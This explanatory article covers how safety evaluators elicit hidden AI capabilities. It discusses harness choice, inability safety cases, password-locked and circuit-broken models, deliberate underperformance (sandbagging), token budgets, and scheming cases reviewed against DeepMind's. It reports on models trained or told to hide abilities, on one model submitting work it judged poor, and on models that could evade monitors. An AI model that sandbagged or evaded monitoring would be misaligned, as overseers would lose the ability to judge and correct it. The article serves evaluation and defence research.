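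METR's ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the tasks to see how much they depended on which tasks were chosen. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so the two were about even. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

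METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, but its time horizon hardly changed. There were some signs that the companies' harnesses didn't suit the test. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway. METR suspects that the model tends not to go back once it has completed an item on its list, and Claude Code's prompt includes an instruction to make such lists.

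The test covered two models, and METR thinks small improvements to how it ran Claude Code and Codex might have raised their scores moderately. People usually check both products' work as they run, which METR's tasks don't allow. METR's early measurements also suggest that the best harness depends on the model, since Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. An evaluator who uses only one of these harnesses could therefore unintentionally favour one company's model.

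## How hard safety evaluators must try

Before releasing a model, a developer may test whether it can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. The developer hopes for a low score, but if the score is low only because the testers used a poor prompt or stopped too early, someone who tries harder after release may find the ability they missed.

Developers have begun to write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In one kind, the inability argument, the developer claims that the model can't do the harmful thing at all. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example with a very strong claim, that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". The evidence in the example is that the model refused forbidden requests in tests. This is poor support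 for the claim, because a model that refuses may still be able to do the task, and a small amount of fine-tuning can often remove the refusal.

### From a low score to a missing ability

Unless luck or leakage has inflated it, a measured score is only a lower bound on C(M), the most that a model can do. To argue that a model is unable to do something, evaluators need an upper bound, so they need more than the score.

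The argument starts by naming the ability and the score T at which it would become dangerous. It then describes who might misuse the model and what they could do. A customer can write prompts and build a harness, while someone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can also fine-tune it. This decides which elicitations count. The testers then try as many of them as they can and report the best score, S. Finally, they add a margin m for what they missed. The argument works only if

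S + m < T

Suppose T is a 20% success rate on a set of hacking tasks, and the testers' best result is 8%. They add 4 percentage points for chance and 10 for better elicitation by someone else. The total is 22%, which is above T, so the argument fails even though the measured score is less than half the threshold.

A model that scores zero on a task may still be able to do it occasionally. If it fails in 50 independent runs, a 95% upper limit on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. At that rate, another 50 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. An attacker may need only one, so the relevant measure is often closer to Access@k than to the average score.

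In an example protocol from METR (2024), a developer's case may depend on 95% confidence that the score is below a threshold. If the 95% interval includes the threshold, the developer must either repeat all the tasks until the interval excludes it, correcting for the choice of when to stop, or treat the model as above the threshold.

### METR's three kinds of failure

The part of the margin that covers better elicitation is harder to estimate. In guidelines published with the protocol, METR (2024) tried to measure what a moderate amount of extra work could reach without making the testers do all of that work. The testers first improve the model's prompts, tools and training on a set of development tasks. They then run it on separate test tasks and sort its failures:

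| Failure | Example | What the testers do on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Let the failure stand, after trying to fix such problems on the development tasks |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Use either of the treatments above |

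How testers treat spurious failures can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model solves 10 of 100 tasks, fails 70 and refuses 20. If the testers count every refusal as a success, it scores 30%. If they remove the refusals and rerun those tasks, and the model does as well on them as on the others, it scores about 12.5%. The first method takes less work and is safer, but it could block the release of a harmless model.

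The testers also read every run that fell short of the best possible score and write down why. Frequent failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. If excluding or redoing some runs lowers the score, the testers may be gaming the test. At the end, they state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team later tries to do so.

METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. It hoped that a small, experienced team could do the elicitation within a month, but warned that misclassifying failures could make the result too high or too low.

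The protocol turns the scores into a time horizon. Tasks at level 0 take a person 1 to 4 minutes, and tasks at each later level take four times as long as those at the level before. If L is the sum of the model's success rates at all the levels, the model's horizon is 4^L minutes. For example, success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% add up to 3.34 and give a horizon of about 1.7 hours.

Small gains at several levels can together move a model past a safety threshold. METR suggested, as a very conservative rule, that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe by acting on its own. If a model has a measured horizon of 45 minutes and better elicitation raises its success rate by 8 percentage points at each of three levels, L rises by 0.24 and the horizon becomes 45 × 4^0.24, or 63 minutes, which is above that threshold.

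### What extra work added to GPT-4

To estimate how much further training and better harnesses can improve a model's performance, METR (2024) tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks that it hadn't used to develop its harnesses. The base model solved about 5% of them. With the same simple harness, the June 2023 version solved 30% because of OpenAI's further training. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in METR's best harness produced a gain of about the same size.

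METR then added more tools, adjusted the prompts and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score only to 38%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. METR took this as tentative evidence that it isn't easy to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well for such tasks. It also tried two publicly available harnesses, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct. Both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest harness with the same model, so a tester who picked either would have underestimated GPT-4.

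Using 8 points as a standard margin would be a mistake. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and someone with the weights could have done more. The tasks weren't chosen for being dangerous, and OpenAI may have put less work into the skills a dangerous task requires, leaving others more room to improve them. The base model's 5% is also uncertain, because METR spent only a day or two on its prompts. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reports that some improvements made after training helped as much as increasing training computation 5 to 20 times, at less than 1% of the cost. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's two harness settings added far more than 8 points.

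METR's current reports centre on time horizons. In early 2026, it also published notes on the limitations of these estimates and how they change with the harness, and corrected a modelling error (METR, 2026). One of the notes, a comparison with Claude Code and Codex, found no clear gain from either product.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

Normally nobody knows which abilities a tester has missed, so researchers have trained models to hide an ability and then measured how much of it different methods recover.

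Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. The score with the password is the known truth, so one can calculate

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

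If a model scores 20% when locked, 70% with the password and 60% after elicitation, the method has recovered 80% of the hidden ability.

For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the ability. MMLU's multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer teaches the model much less. Examples from one locked subject often unlocked others, even if each had its own password, but examples from a subject that had never been locked didn't help much.

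The method depends on having good examples. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed far below its own hidden ability, no matter how many examples it was given. This would be a serious problem for a tester looking for an ability that no human expert has.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training without examples, by rewarding correct answers. This recovered most of the coding ability but worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one. The locked model hardly ever produced a correct solution, so there was almost nothing to reward.

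These experiments say little about prompting, because the researchers made no special effort to protect the locked models against clever prompts. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, compared prompting with fine-tuning on models taken from *The Elicitation Game*. Two were password-locked. The other two were "circuit-broken", which means that training disrupts the model's internal activity on the questions it is supposed to fail. With prefill, the tester writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets it continue. The table shows accuracy after each method:

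| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |

"Base" and "instruct" refer to Mistral before and after training to follow instructions. The comparison doesn't include scores with the password, so it can't show what share of the hidden ability each method recovered, but it does show that the best method depends on how the ability was hidden. Five examples in the prompt worked best on the locked models and worst on the circuit-broken base model, where they recovered less than half as much as prefill did. A tester who tried only one method could have missed much of what a model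 could do.

The poor results for fine-tuning on the locked models seem to contradict Greenblatt and colleagues. The kind of question may explain much of the difference, if these models also needed hundreds of multiple-choice examples. Niyigaba and colleagues were also promoting their own method, which adjusts only the parts of the network whose connections change most when a model underperforms. It beat ordinary fine-tuning on three of the four models, but on the locked instruct model it reached 51.6%, compared with 51.4% from putting five examples in the prompt.

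A second experiment used ordinary models that were told to do badly on purpose. On MMLU, five examples raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27.3% to 73.0% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24.3% to 15.6%. Fine-tuning the whole model raised Mistral's score to 68.1%. On a set of science questions, Llama-3.3-70B scored 6.5% when told to fail. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so a score that low is a warning sign of deliberate failure. Unless its answers were unreadable, the model must have been able to identify many of the right ones in order to avoid them.

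*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that prompting was unreliable at exposing models trained to underperform, while fine-tuning on one correct demonstration consistently restored their full performance. Fine-tuning sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score afterward doesn't show that a model was hiding an ability. Whether the training uncovered an ability or added one matters less in a safety case. If people can download the weights, they can do the same fine-tuning, and the danger is the same either way. If the model is available only through a service that doesn't allow fine-tuning, the higher score may overstate what its users could do.

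All the hiding in these studies was artificial. A password is a simple trigger, and an ability that a model hides for other reasons may be harder to recover. In a toy experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking models took two to four times as much data if they had been locked from the start of training rather than afterwards.

### Budgets of millions of tokens

Some abilities stay hidden only because the test ends too soon. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger inference budgets than usual. They used one simple harness, which summarised old parts of the conversation and let the model submit answers repeatedly.

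| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Tested budget, tokens | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
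| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their token budgets were already large and less than doubled. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on them when measured from 1 million tokens instead. On HealthBench, however, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gains there and on Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models.

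Hacking tasks benefit more consistently from larger token budgets. All ten models that AISI tested on its short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Success increased by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. A developer with a danger threshold of 20% would find that model below the threshold at the smaller budget and above it at the larger one.

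Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the hardest ones first. A fixed budget can also make progress look slower than it is, because newer models make better use of a large budget. AISI estimates that the best models complete cyber tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks about 14 hours long at the same rate with 50 million. AISI says the longest task in the set takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation. The growth trend in task length over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

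A tester can check whether a larger budget would still help. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

The evaluators treat the curve of score against tokens as nearly flat if the score grows by less than 1 percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 40.0% at 5 million tokens and 40.2% at 10 million, growth is 0.2 / log10(2), or about 0.7 points per tenfold increase, so more tokens would probably add little. A better harness could still raise the score.

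Feedback also affects how much a larger budget helps. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Giving the model this feedback is realistic for some dangers, such as hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked. It is too generous for dangers that depend on solving open research questions, because those have no answer key.

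### Limits on effort

Safety testers can't try everything, and cost is one good reason to stop. A single run at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, which is affordable, but a reliable estimate takes many tasks and several runs of each. If each doubling of the budget raises success by the same amount, each further gain costs twice as much as the one before. METR's method also takes a lot of human labour, because somebody has to read the failed runs.

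Results obtained with extreme effort may not reflect what any real user would get. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run, and in their main analysis they gave credit if any submission was right. On most of the benchmarks, scores were lower when only the first or last submission counted, and a user who can't recognise the right answer would get the lower score.

Irregular's measure, cost per success, helps evaluators decide which budgets are realistic. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a short run costs $1 and works 1% of the time, while a long run costs $10 and works 30% of the time. A success costs $100 with short runs and about $33 with long ones, so even an attacker with little money would choose the long runs. As prices fall, many more people may be able to afford a budget that only a government could afford today,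 so evaluators need to update the estimate after the model's release.

The strongest reason for a limit is that it keeps results comparable between laboratories. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI caps its cyber time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens to keep them comparable. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. McFadyen and colleagues also chose simple methods that worked the same way for every model, and accepted that these wouldn't bring out everything each model could do.

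A score measured on a capped budget is useful for following progress, but it is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Evaluators can serve both purposes by publishing scores at several budgets. Scores at low budgets show what a casual user might achieve and allow comparisons between models, while scores at high budgets are closer to what a determined group could do. For a decision about release, testers should also add whatever fine-tuning and special tools the expected attackers could use, even if nobody can compare the result with another laboratory's.

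METR's protocol sets cautious thresholds, which can produce false alarms, so it recommends that a developer who crosses one should often pause and run better tests before paying for expensive safeguards. METR acknowledged that a developer under commercial pressure could design the new tests to give the answer it wanted.

### What readers need to know

Outsiders can't judge a low score without knowing how hard the evaluators tried. AISI wants evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. In March 2026 it said that some did, but that the practice was inconsistent. McFadyen and colleagues would also have evaluators disclose the rules on repeated submissions and feedback.

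*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a broader reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, with 28 criteria in six categories, because reports often gave outsiders too little information to judge the quality of the tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard, partly to find changes that would make the results noticeably easier to understand. Those reports came out before the standard, so gaps in them don't show that the developers ignored it.

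To judge an inability argument, readers need to know the test settings, what score would have counted as dangerous, which attackers the testers had in mind, and whether they removed refusals or fine-tuned the model. Scores at half and full budget would show whether the test stopped too early. A list of methods that failed would also be useful.

### Safety cases that don't rely on inability

Google DeepMind has written an inability case for scheming, which means a model secretly working against its developer. DeepMind argued that the model lacked two abilities scheming requires: basic awareness of its own situation and enough stealth to avoid detection. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concludes that the test results didn't justify this conclusion. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose, the awareness tests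 covered a narrow range, and the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. The reviewers also argue, from experience in other safety-critical industries, that testing a system's behaviour from the outside can never be enough on its own for such a high-stakes decision.

That standard is stricter than METR's and would rule out most inability arguments for powerful models. It seems right for scheming, because a model that can scheme might also recognise the test and hide the ability, but it is less convincing for a weak model that fails simple tasks after extensive fine-tuning.

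The alternative is a control argument, which accepts that the model may have the ability and relies on safeguards to prevent its use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on DeepMind's case and lists doubts that could defeat each part of it. One is that human results were so noisy that the comparison between people and the model reversed on two of five tasks. Another is that the model might recognise a test and change its behaviour. Many of these doubts would defeat an argument from inability alone, but they weaken the new case less, since it relies mainly on control. According to the paper, there is a strong case for dropping the inability part.

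Control still requires elicitation because the safeguards have to work against the model's full ability. If testers underestimate how well a model can hide its actions, they may approve a monitoring system that the model can evade.
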